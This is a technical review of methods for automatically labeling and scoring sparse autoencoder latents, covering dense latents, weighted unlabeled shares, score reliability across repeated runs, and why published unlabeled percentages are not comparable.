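A latent that fires on 10 percent of a 10-million-token corpus has one million activations, and the 40 strongest are only 0.004 percent of them. If the latent responds to something that varies by degree, such as how far a word is from the start of its sentence, these examples show only the extreme.

The Boltz-1 study examines a protein model, whose input is a chain of amino acids, and counts a latent as firing when it reaches 60 percent of its maximum activation. One latent fires on about 3 percent of leucines, a common amino acid, at that threshold, but on half of them at 15 percent of the maximum. The explainer received short windows centered on the latent's peaks and labeled it as firing on leucine or isoleucine at one end of a helix. The label named the right amino acids but was wrong about the location, because the ones the latent fired on were no more likely than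 usual to be at the end of a helix.

Seven of the 17 latents that passed the study's intruder test were graded like this one, and the other ten fired only in particular contexts. The researchers could test the label's claim about context on six of the graded latents, and it held up for two of them, compared with nine of the ten others. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an explainer may describe a context that happens to surround a latent's strongest activations and miss the broader signal.

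Yes-or-no scores can't correct this mistake because they ignore how strongly a latent fires, as the example of "sums of money" showed.

A graded test avoids this problem. In a Google DeepMind research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) had the scorer estimate the strongest activation in each excerpt on a coarse scale. They scored each label by the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the true values, which can distinguish good labels from bad ones even if the latent fires in every excerpt.

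### Whether training creates dense latents

Early work treated dense latents as a flaw. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared JumpReLU, TopK and the older Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, but these never exceeded 0.06 percent of an SAE's latents, or about 78 of 131,000. The researchers found these latents less interpretable but gave no separate scores for them. They expected that changing the training loss could reduce the number of such latents, perhaps with less accurate reconstruction.

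Smith and colleagues made such a change. The usual JumpReLU penalty is proportional to the average number of active latents per token, which equals the sum of the firing rates p of all M latents:

average number active = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M

One latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore costs as much as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1 percent. If the dense latent helps reconstruction more, training has no reason to avoid it. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the firing rate:

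penalty ∝ Σ p_i (1 + p_i / p₀)

When p₀ is 10 percent, the penalty is six times as large as before for a latent that fires on half of tokens, but only 1 percent larger for one that fires on 0.1 percent. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse at the same sparsity.

That result makes dense latents look like a product of the training loss. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they instead reflect something in the model's activations. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as the first. It had almost none. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary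 latents did not have this effect. The result held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

The two findings are compatible. The model seems to use some directions in its activations on a large share of tokens, and the SAE's loss determines whether those directions get their own latents. With the new penalty, the SAE may spread the same information over many rarer latents or lose some of it. Neither experiment shows that people can interpret these directions. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

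They also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The explainer sees only one half at a time, and if it can't describe the quantity, the experimenter may count two unlabeled latents when only one quantity lacks a description.

### Six kinds of dense latent

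Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, using an automatic test for each:

| Kind | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current passage | Over 75% of changes in topic go the right way when the latent is turned up |
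| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token; some affect the model's uncertainty | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten output directions with the least effect |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires |
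| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

A latent can belong to one of these kinds and still lack a usable label. Alphabet latents are the easiest to name, if labels that describe a latent's effect on the output count. One fires on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "r". Alphabet latents make up a fifth of the dense latents in the last layer.

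Nullspace latents make up another 40 percent of the dense latents in that layer. Neither kind of label suits them, because the text that activates them has no clear pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly rare in the training data. Removing the directions of some of these latents changed the model's uncertainty about the next token much more than removing the directions of random latents. A person could say that such a latent helps regulate the model's confidence, but a scorer couldn't use that description to choose between two excerpts.

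Context-binding latents are a problem for any method that takes exemplars from many documents. Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash five excerpts at a time for one such latent. When all five came from the same passage, the labels were specific, with one about the band Greta Van Fleet and another about trauma in children. When they came from different passages, the labels became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

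A dense latent may mark whichever idea is current, so that its meaning changes from passage to passage. To test this, Sun and colleagues turned up each latent in a pair while Gemma continued a passage, and a judge compared the continuation with excerpts that activated the two latents. For the 11 best pairs, the judge found the match unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the excerpts came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages. This supports the idea but doesn't rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has identified. Labels written from one passage may also be too specific for any latent, dense or not.

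If the idea is right, "the topic now under discussion" would be an accurate label for such a latent, but it would fail detection scoring because nearly every passage has a topic. The latent would then count as unlabeled even though people understood its role.

Even if every latent that fits one of the six kinds counts as labeled, more than half of the dense latents remain unlabeled. Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration, and the sorting covers only one model, with one size of SAE per layer.

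### Counting latents or counting activations

An average over uniformly sampled latents gives a latent that fires on half of all tokens the same weight as one that fires once in 100,000. Smith and colleagues argue that this hides frequent latents that are hard to interpret, and recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing rate. Applied to the unlabeled share, that gives

weighted unlabeled share = (sum of the firing rates of unlabeled latents) / (sum of all firing rates)

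They illustrate the problem with an imaginary SAE in which most latents each fire on one particular pair of tokens and the rest copy the input. For Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 131,072 latents could use 3,584 to copy the input, leaving 127,488 for token pairs. Only 2.7 percent of the latents would be unlabeled, but they would make up nearly all the latents active on a given token. An experimenter would notice thousands of latents firing at once, but could more easily miss a few dozen dense latents.

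Take an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 80 are active on an average token, and suppose that 50 of the latents fire half the time. Those 50 are 0.3 percent of the latents, but they contribute 25 of the 80 activations per token, or 31 percent. If a quarter of the other latents are unlabeled and fire as often as the labeled ones, the two shares are:

| | Unlabeled share | Weighted unlabeled share |
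|---|---|---|
| All 50 dense latents have good labels | 24.9% | 17.2% |
| None of them does | 25.2% | 48.4% |

A uniform sample of latents may not include any dense ones. For *Jumping Ahead*, five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found those from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs similarly interpretable. If at most 0.06 percent of the latents in each SAE were dense, the chance that the sample included one or more was at most about 22 percent. The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence about dense latents.

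Smith and colleagues compared the uniform and weighted averages on SAEs with 131,000 latents from one layer of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The uniform averages had no clear pattern. The weighted averages fell as more latents were active per token, except in SAEs trained with the new penalty, where they rose beyond a certain point. Smith and colleagues could not explain this rise. Interpretability fell as firing rate rose at every level of sparsity, although SAEs trained with the new penalty still had some frequent latents that scored well. These results are average scores with no pass mark, so they don't show what weighted share of latents would be left unlabeled.

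EleutherAI found that a scorer recognized 42 percent of the latents active on a token. This is the closest result to a share weighted by firing frequency, because it counts a latent each time it fires.

The weighted share better measures how much of the activity on a typical token people can label, while the ordinary share better measures how many of an SAE's latents have a usable label. Weighting also makes the result depend more on the corpus, because a latent that fires often in chat transcripts may fire rarely in news articles. A latent that fires often is also not necessarily important. Many nullspace latents would get a large weight, but removing some of them had almost no effect on the model's uncertainty.

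### The protein model's frequent latents

A judge can fail a dense latent even when no label is involved. In an early comparison, the Boltz-1 study found that almost none of the latents it examined from a high-frequency band were "crisply interpretable" on intruder detection, but it gives no count for that band. The SAE has 2,048 latents and keeps 256 active at each position in the protein, so the average latent is active at 12.5 percent of positions, which would make it dense by the usual definition for language models.

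The study then moved to a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate, which supplied the 141 latents mentioned earlier. The two pass marks give very different results for them:

| Pass mark | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of intruders identified | 17 (12%) | 124 (88%) |
| Better than chance at p < 0.05 | 61 (43%) | 80 (57%) |

The typical latent had 42 trials, and guessing would get about eight right. A latent needed 21 correct answers to meet the first threshold but only 14 to meet the second. These figures are for the lower band, so we can't tell from them how many frequent latents would pass.

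In an early version of the test, the judge could write only 16 tokens per answer and scored 0.17 on latents known to track a single amino acid, no better than guessing. With 512 tokens, it scored 0.97. Without these known cases, the researchers could have blamed the low scores on uninterpretable latents instead of the token limit.

Even with the longer answers, the judge relied mostly on which amino acids were marked. A rule that compared only those amino acids was right in 36.3 percent of trials, and the judge was right in 34.3 percent. Of the 17 latents that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the other windows. The judge identified 15 percent of those intruders, which is no better than guessing.

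The judge would therefore probably fail a frequent latent that tracked position or context, even if the latent followed a clear rule. Almost no latents in the high-frequency band were judged interpretable, so removing the label from the test does not solve the problem, but those latents may still be coherent.

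## Repeated scoring of the same latents

Most studies score each latent once, so readers can't tell whether the same latents would fail again. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents several times, changing one part of the pipeline in each experiment. The average detection score barely changed between random draws of excerpts, but the scores of individual latents changed so much that repeating the test would leave a largely different set unlabeled.

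### One change at a time

The experiments used an SAE with 16,384 latents from Pythia-160M and one with 65,536 latents from Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment and compared four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, except in the experiment on explainers, also wrote the labels.

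The first experiment varied the corpus, using the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each latent, the second drew five random sets of ten excerpts from the 100 that activated it most strongly. Unlike the comparisons of strong and stratified exemplars, this experiment used the same selection rule for every set, so the sets should differ only by chance. The third gave the same exemplars to Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and the fourth reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

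### The intraclass correlation

To measure how well a latent's scores agree from run to run, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The ICC is 1 if each latent's score is the same in every run. It is about 0 if a latent's scores are no closer to each other than to the scores of other latents. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

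| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
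| | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Detection scores stayed consistent when the explainer or the wording changed, but were much less consistent when the excerpts changed. The two explainers are similar in ability, so a much weaker one might have changed the scores more. Fuzzing scores were inconsistent in every comparison, even when only the wording changed.

Low agreement between corpora can be legitimate, because a latent may respond to different things in different kinds of text. For example, one Pythia latent got a label about bacterial infections on the Pile and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code. But simulation scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

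The disagreement between draws probably comes mainly from the test excerpts, to which van der Ben and colleagues also attribute it. The labels don't explain most of it. For one Pythia latent, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Randomness in the scorer's answers is also an unlikely cause, because when Chen had Jev score identical inputs twice, the token-level predictions correlated at 0.995 or higher.

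### Draws that shift every score

The simulation results have a further problem. These are the average scores for each draw:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The averages differ by more than 0.5, and they follow almost the same pattern for both models. If each latent had its own independent draw, averages over this many latents should differ by only a few hundredths. A shared random seed may have caused this by giving every latent excerpts of the same ranks, or in the same order.

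The version of the ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws treats such a shift as disagreement about each latent. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call that version invalid and misleading when some runs score everything higher than others. Treating the shift as disagreement also explains how the ICC can be negative. With the shift removed, the published averages and standard deviations give an ICC of roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The order of the latents is therefore still unreliable, but it is not "less consistent than chance", the phrase van der Ben and colleagues use.

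For simulation scoring, even the unlabeled share depends on the draw. If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is 0.2, about 9 percent of the Pythia latents would be unlabeled in draw 2 and about 92 percent in draw 4.

### A stable share with changing members

Average detection scores were much steadier, ranging from 0.611 to 0.629 across the five draws on Pythia and from 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found similar stability in SAEBench's label score. Five runs with different random seeds on one Gemma 2 2B SAE averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. SAEBench normally picks a new random sample of latents for each run, so this result suggests that the average is stable but can't show whether individual latents keep their scores.

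Suppose an experimenter scores 1,000 latents and calls the lowest 300 unlabeled. The same rule leaves 300 unlabeled on a second draw. If scores from the two draws are normally distributed and correlate at 0.18, as for detection on Pythia, only about 112 of the first 300 (37 percent) are unlabeled again, compared with 90 expected by chance. The other 188 now count as labeled, and 188 latents that passed the first time replace them.

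With five such draws, about three quarters of the latents would be unlabeled at least once, and only about 1 percent every time. An experimenter who ran the test once would report that 30 percent of the latents were unlabeled and could publish a list of them. A second run would leave about the same share unlabeled, but most of the latents on the first list would not be on the second.

The same calculation shows how much each kind of change disturbs the list:

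| Change | ICC for detection | Unlabeled latents that are unlabeled again |
|---|---|---|
| New draw, Apertus | 0.071 | 33% |
| New draw, Pythia | 0.178 | 37% |
| Other explainer, Pythia | 0.747 | 67% |
| Other explainer, Apertus | 0.846 | 74% |
| New wording, Apertus | 0.926 | 82% |

Even with an ICC that van der Ben and colleagues call good, a quarter of the list of unlabeled latents changes when the same latents are scored again. This matters most for studying the unlabeled latents themselves, for example to find out whether they represent concepts that people have no word for. After a single draw of excerpts, most of the latents on the list may be there because of which excerpts were drawn.

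### Overlap among the highest-scoring latents

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the k latents with the highest scores in each run. They divided the number of latents in both lists by the number in either list (the Jaccard index), then divided the result by its approximate value for random lists:

lift = Jaccard index / [k / (2N − k)]

N is the number of latents scored, and a lift of 1 means the lists overlap about as much as random lists would. For the top ten latents on detection, the lift between draws was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. Both lifts correspond to fewer than one shared latent out of ten. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten stayed the same.

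The two explainers' top-ten lists for Pythia had only one latent in common, even though the ICC for detection was 0.747. Ties may be part of the reason. Each detection score comes from yes-or-no answers on ten firing and ten non-firing excerpts, so it can move only in steps of 0.05. In the 31 examples the paper prints, every detection score is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. Many latents must therefore share a score, and the choice among them can be arbitrary. With a pass mark of 0.60, a single changed answer could also decide whether a latent passes.

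The paper reports these overlaps for the best-scoring latents but not for the worst. Scores at the lower end could be more stable, for instance if some latents fail whichever excerpts the scorer receives. The 37 percent estimate assumes that these scores are as unstable as the rest.

### Why the type of SAE explained so little

To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues modeled each score as a sum:

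score = overall average + latent + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each term after the first is a random quantity, and the model estimates how much each one varies. The published breakdown also includes wording. Architecture means the type of SAE: BatchTopK, Matryoshka or a standard ReLU SAE. These are the results for detection:

| | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
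| Pythia | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Apertus | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |

For simulation, the draw was the largest source of variation on both models, accounting for about half, while architecture accounted for 2 to 3 percent. The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages, but in both versions pipeline choices account for more of the variation than architecture does.

The five percentages add up to 100 without including differences between latents, although the model has a term for them. Each percentage is therefore a share of the variation from the five sources combined, not of all the variation in scores.

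The comparison also makes an effect of architecture harder to see, because different SAEs have different latents and van der Ben and colleagues could compare only the overall distributions of their scores. On Pythia, the average detection scores for the three architectures were 0.657, 0.678 and 0.658. Architecture could explain little of the variation in individual scores and still produce a measurable difference in averages. For example, if one SAE's latents score 0.04 higher on average than another's, and individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, architecture explains about 4 percent of the variation. With 250 latents from each SAE, that gap is still more than four times its standard error.

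On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection, and the other two architectures averaged about 0.62. The paper describes all the differences between architectures as small, but this one is about 0.7 of the reported standard deviations, which is medium to large on the paper's own scale. Architecture may not be the cause. The same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.60 to 0.62 in the experiments on draws and explainers, possibly because those included fewer latents with only a handful of firing excerpts.

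Chanin provides separate evidence that label scores can't easily distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and the label score was not one of them. He estimates that label scores from two single runs of SAEBench must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

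### When latents differ little

A low ICC can mean that the test is noisy or that the latents have similar true scores. If every latent in a sample had a true detection score of 0.61, even a test with little noise would give an ICC of about 0, because there would be no stable differences between the latents.

The detection results are close to this case. In the draws on Pythia, scores averaged about 0.61 to 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. If the answers on the 20 excerpts are independent, sampling error alone should produce a standard deviation of at least 0.065, so the observed spread is no larger than expected if all the latents were equally easy to label. All the exemplars, and all the test excerpts on which a latent fired, came from that latent's 100 strongest activations, which may have made the latents look more alike than they are.

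The small test also limits how far the result applies. Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per latent, ten times as many. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average over m runs with independent errors:

reliability = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With m = 10, an ICC of 0.178 rises to 0.68 and one of 0.071 rises to 0.43. If a longer test works like an average of short ones, the list of unlabeled latents in a study with 200 excerpts should be considerably more stable than the example of 1,000 latents suggests, but it should still change substantially between scoring runs.

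The study is also limited to one layer of each model and a single scorer, and some comparisons include only about 100 latents. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, repeated its label scoring with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at more than 0.81 for every method. This suggests that replacing the scorer with a related model affects scores less than replacing the excerpts, but *C²R* used a different pipeline.

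Van der Ben and colleagues measured whether a score repeats (reliability), not whether it reflects how well people can name the latent (validity). One Apertus latent's detection score was stable across four corpora, at 0.60 on three and 0.65 on the other, even though its four labels were unrelated: titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions with "by", and assembly code.

### Fuzzing and human ratings

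The finding that fuzzing is unreliable seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, who found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other score, with a correlation of 0.69. A score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a correlation of 0.69 requires a reliability of at least 0.48. The ICC for fuzzing across draws was 0.349 on Pythia and 0.162 on Apertus, which would cap the correlation at about 0.59 and 0.40, so the two results can't both hold for the same test.

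The two groups used nearly the same fuzzing prompt but got very different scores. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for labels by Llama 3.1 70B, while van der Ben and colleagues got averages between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Scores this close to chance are mostly noise, so rewording the label will change the ranking. The low scores could come from the scorer, the SAEs or the way the pipeline placed the marks.

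The low coefficients are therefore good evidence against this version of fuzzing but only weak evidence against fuzzing in general. Fuzzing also had the highest ICC of the four scores across draws, though even that ICC was poor. Repeating the draws in a pipeline where fuzzing scores are well above chance would be more informative than either study alone.

### The stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before they interpret its scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one factor, preferably the random draw, which takes the fewest resources to repeat. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top latents is at least 2. Passing is a minimum condition for comparing SAEs and doesn't show that the scores are valid. Comparing labels can't replace this test, because labels from different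 draws were similar even when their scores differed.

The threshold for lift is lenient. The Pythia draws contain 239 latents, so a lift of 2 for the top ten means that fewer than one of the ten reappears on average. Detection on Pythia passes this part of the check with a lift of 2.09, but it fails on the ICC and on the lift for the top 20.

For the unlabeled share, comparing which latents fail in each draw would be more useful. A researcher could then report the share that fails in every draw alongside the usual share from a single run. The five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 language model calls and six hours, so this is practical for a sample of latents.

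Averaging several draws would also make the list itself more reliable. By the formula above, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75.

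## Why published percentages cannot be compared

Published unlabeled shares range from 0 to 99.7 percent, but comparing them does not show whether one SAE's latents are easier to label than another's. The studies differ in their judges, pass marks and choice of latents, and many percentages in the literature are not shares of latents. Repeating one pipeline usually gives a similar share each time, even though different latents fail, but that does not make shares from different pipelines comparable.

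### Published unlabeled shares

These studies report an unlabeled share, or a pass rate that converts into one:

| Study | Unlabeled share | Judge and criterion | Sample, evidence and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 99.7% | GPT-4 predicts activations from the label and scores at least 0.8 | 307,200 neurons of GPT-2; strongest and random excerpts |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025 | 43% | Sentences that Gemini 1.5 Pro writes to activate the latent do so more, on average, than sentences it writes not to | Residual-stream latents of Gemma 2 2B; labels from strongly activating text |
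| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | 0%, 4% or 16% | Two language models look for a concept of one to three words | 25 latents per type of SAE; activating excerpts; no test on new text |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne, 2026 | 38% | The researchers find the label accurate, well scoped and readable | First 50 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B; labels from Delphi |
| *SAE-Audit*, 2026 | 54% or 75% | A standard test or a harder one | Latents from one layer of a language model, in a study of clinical-trial prediction |
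| Boltz-1 study, 2026 | 88% | A language model finds the intruder in at least half of the trials, without a label | 141 of 150 latents from one band of firing rates; protein sequences |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 20%, or at most 14% for input labels alone | At least 80% of test sentences of each kind behave as the input label predicts; two further tests cover the output | 250 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B; up to ten rounds of revision |
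| Liu and Deng, 2026 | 76% | No judge; the tokens that the latent promotes are similar, and its effect is concentrated on a few of them | SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B; weights only, no text |

The highest and lowest percentages differ largely because of the criteria used, since proposing a concept is much easier than predicting activations token by token. OpenAI also scored neurons instead of latents.

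Studies can also report similar percentages while measuring different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts classed 43 to 47 percent of latents as noise. The 43 percent from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is the share of latents whose labels failed a test. Some of these latents may have a clear pattern that the explainer missed, so the figure is not evidence that a similar share of latents is noise.

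### Pass marks on different scales

One way to put pass marks on a common scale is to measure how far each one is from guessing to a perfect score:

adjusted pass mark = (pass mark − score from guessing) / (1 − score from guessing)

Pass marks can be adjusted for guessing by rescaling them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The Boltz-1 judge had to find 50 percent of the intruders, and guessing finds 20 percent, so the adjusted pass mark is 0.38. Guessing scores 50 percent on detection and on the input test by Liu and colleagues. A pass mark of 0.63 on detection therefore becomes 0.26, and the input test's required 80 percent accuracy on both kinds of sentence becomes 0.60. OpenAI's 0.8 stays the same because predictions unrelated to the activations already score about 0.

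Pass marks don't explain the difference in shares. The Boltz-1 study had the more lenient pass mark but failed 88 percent of its latents, while Liu and colleagues failed at most 14 percent on input labels. Their agent could revise a label up to ten times against the test it had to pass, whereas the Boltz-1 judge had no label to work with and got one attempt at each trial. The formula corrects for lucky guesses but doesn't measure how hard a test is.

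### Averages that look like shares

Much of the early evidence that SAE latents are interpretable does not include the share of latents left unlabeled. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared average simulation scores for samples of 150 latents and other directions in a small Pythia model. The latents scored higher than directions from older methods such as principal component analysis, especially in early layers.

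In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a human rater scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. On a rubric that went up to 14, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The gap is large, but a median of 12 only means that at least half of the latents' ratings were 12 or higher, and the rest could be nearly as high or close to zero.

Human ratings by category come closer to an unlabeled share. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had raters answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a latent was interpretable. To calculate a share, a reader has to decide whether "maybe" counts as unlabeled. If raters gave 50 percent "yes", 30 percent "maybe" and 20 percent "no", the share would be either 20 or 50 percent. *Jumping Ahead*, the later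 paper on JumpReLU SAEs, also used human raters, but its 405 latents came from 81 SAEs. With five latents per SAE, one changed rating would move an SAE's share by 20 percentage points.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied a similar explain-and-score procedure to latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The most relevant percentages are for latents that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. These made up about 2 percent of an SAE with 1 million latents and about 65 percent of one with 34 million.

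Some recent averages are easier to mistake for shares because they have a percent sign. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "auto-interpretability scores (%)" of 71.6 to 79.5 for ordinary SAEs on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. These scores are average accuracies, which would be about 50 percent on a balanced test even if every label were useless. A score of 79.5 percent therefore does not mean that 20.5 percent of the latents in that layer are unlabeled.

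The same average score can occur with almost any share of unlabeled latents. Suppose the pass mark is 0.70 and the average score is 0.75. No latents are unlabeled if they all score 0.75, but half are unlabeled if half score 0.50 and the other half score 1.00.

The spread of the scores also affects comparisons within a study. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with transcoders, similar networks that predict a model component's output from its input. Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, skip transcoder latents averaged 80.9 percent on detection, while SAE latents averaged 70.2 percent and their scores were more spread out.

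Suppose the pass mark is 0.60 and each method's scores are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.15, about 25 percent of the SAE latents and 8 percent of the skip transcoder latents would be unlabeled. If the skip transcoder's standard deviation were 0.10 instead, its share would be 2 percent. The average scores show which method did better, but how much the unlabeled shares differ depends on how the scores are distributed.

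### One pipeline, different protocols

Two studies can use the same software and still not be comparable. The transcoder study used the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues released. So did *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), which trained one SAE for several neighboring layers to save compute. Both studies collected activations over 10 million tokens and used 32-token excerpts, but they made different choices after that.

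In the transcoder study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label from 40 exemplars, four from each of ten activation levels, and scored it on 50 firing and 50 non-firing excerpts. The averages cover about 500 latents for detection and fuzzing, but only 50 for simulation. Ghilardi and colleagues sampled 64 latents per SAE and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer, giving the explainer ten examples that activated the latent and ten random ones.

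The random examples give the explainer evidence about where the latent stays inactive, which the usual prompt lacks. In their literature survey, van der Ben and colleagues credit the original pipeline paper with finding that labels become more specific but less sensitive when the explainer receives only activating examples. Ghilardi and colleagues also used a quarter as many activating examples as the transcoder study. In the earlier tests on Gemma, cutting the number of activating examples from 40 to 10 raised the estimated unlabeled share by about ten percentage points.

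Small samples also make percentages hard to compare. If the true unlabeled share of an SAE is 25 percent, a random sample of 64 latents will usually give a figure within about 11 percentage points of that, and a sample of 500 within about 4. Two samples of 64 from the same SAE could therefore easily differ by 10 points.

Pythia-160M appears in both of these studies and in two others, which makes it a useful test of whether a shared model is enough for a comparison:

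| Study | Latents in the SAE | Active per token | Explainer | Exemplars | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, transcoder study | 32,768 | 32 | Llama 3.1 70B | 40 across the activation range | 70.2% on detection |
| Ghilardi and colleagues | 12,288 | 128 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 firing, 10 random | Plotted against the similarity of grouped layers |
| Cui and colleagues | 24,576 | 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | Strongest | 71.6% to 79.5%, by layer |
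| van der Ben and colleagues | 16,384 | 160 | Gemini Flash | 10 strongest | 0.655 on detection (AUROC) |

Ranking the SAEs by the last column would mix differences in the latents with differences in the explainers and tests. The activations also differ, since the SAEs in the transcoder study were trained on the output of the MLP layers and those in *Group-SAE* on the residual stream. The comparison of SAEs with skip transcoders is sounder because both went through the same protocol.

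Even experiments in a single paper can use different protocols. In one experiment on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues gave the explainer the ten strongest excerpts from the Pile, and detection scores averaged 0.655 with a standard deviation of 0.086. In the experiment on random draws, scores from the first draw averaged 0.611 with a standard deviation of 0.053. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a pass mark of 0.60 leaves about 26 percent of latents unlabeled in the first experiment and 42 percent in the second. Both experiments used the same SAE, explainer, scorer and corpus, although the samples of latents may have differed.

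### Latents that nobody scores

The unlabeled share also depends on which latents a study excludes. Studies commonly drop latents that fire too rarely to provide enough exemplars for the explainer, and the number dropped depends on the corpus. For the Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 30 percent per layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, compared with 15 percent on the Pile. The share that never fired was 15 percent on RedPajama-v2 and 1 percent on the Pile.

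Suppose a study excludes 30 percent of an SAE's latents from scoring and finds that 70 percent of the rest pass. The unlabeled share of the scored latents is 30 percent. But only 49 percent of all the SAE's latents (70 percent of 70 percent) have a passing label, so the unlabeled share is 51 percent if the excluded latents count as unlabeled.

More generally, if e is the fraction of latents that the study excludes and p is the pass rate among the rest, the share of all latents without a passing label is

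unlabeled share of all latents = 1 − (1 − e) × p

This is an upper limit on the share that a full test would find, since some of the excluded latents might have passed. If all of them had passed, only the scored failures would be unlabeled, which gives a lower limit of (1 − e) × (1 − p). The table applies both limits to a pass rate of 70 percent:

| SAE and corpus | Excluded | Unlabeled among scored latents | Unlabeled among all latents |
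|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents, RedPajama-v2 | 30% | 30% | 21% to 51% |
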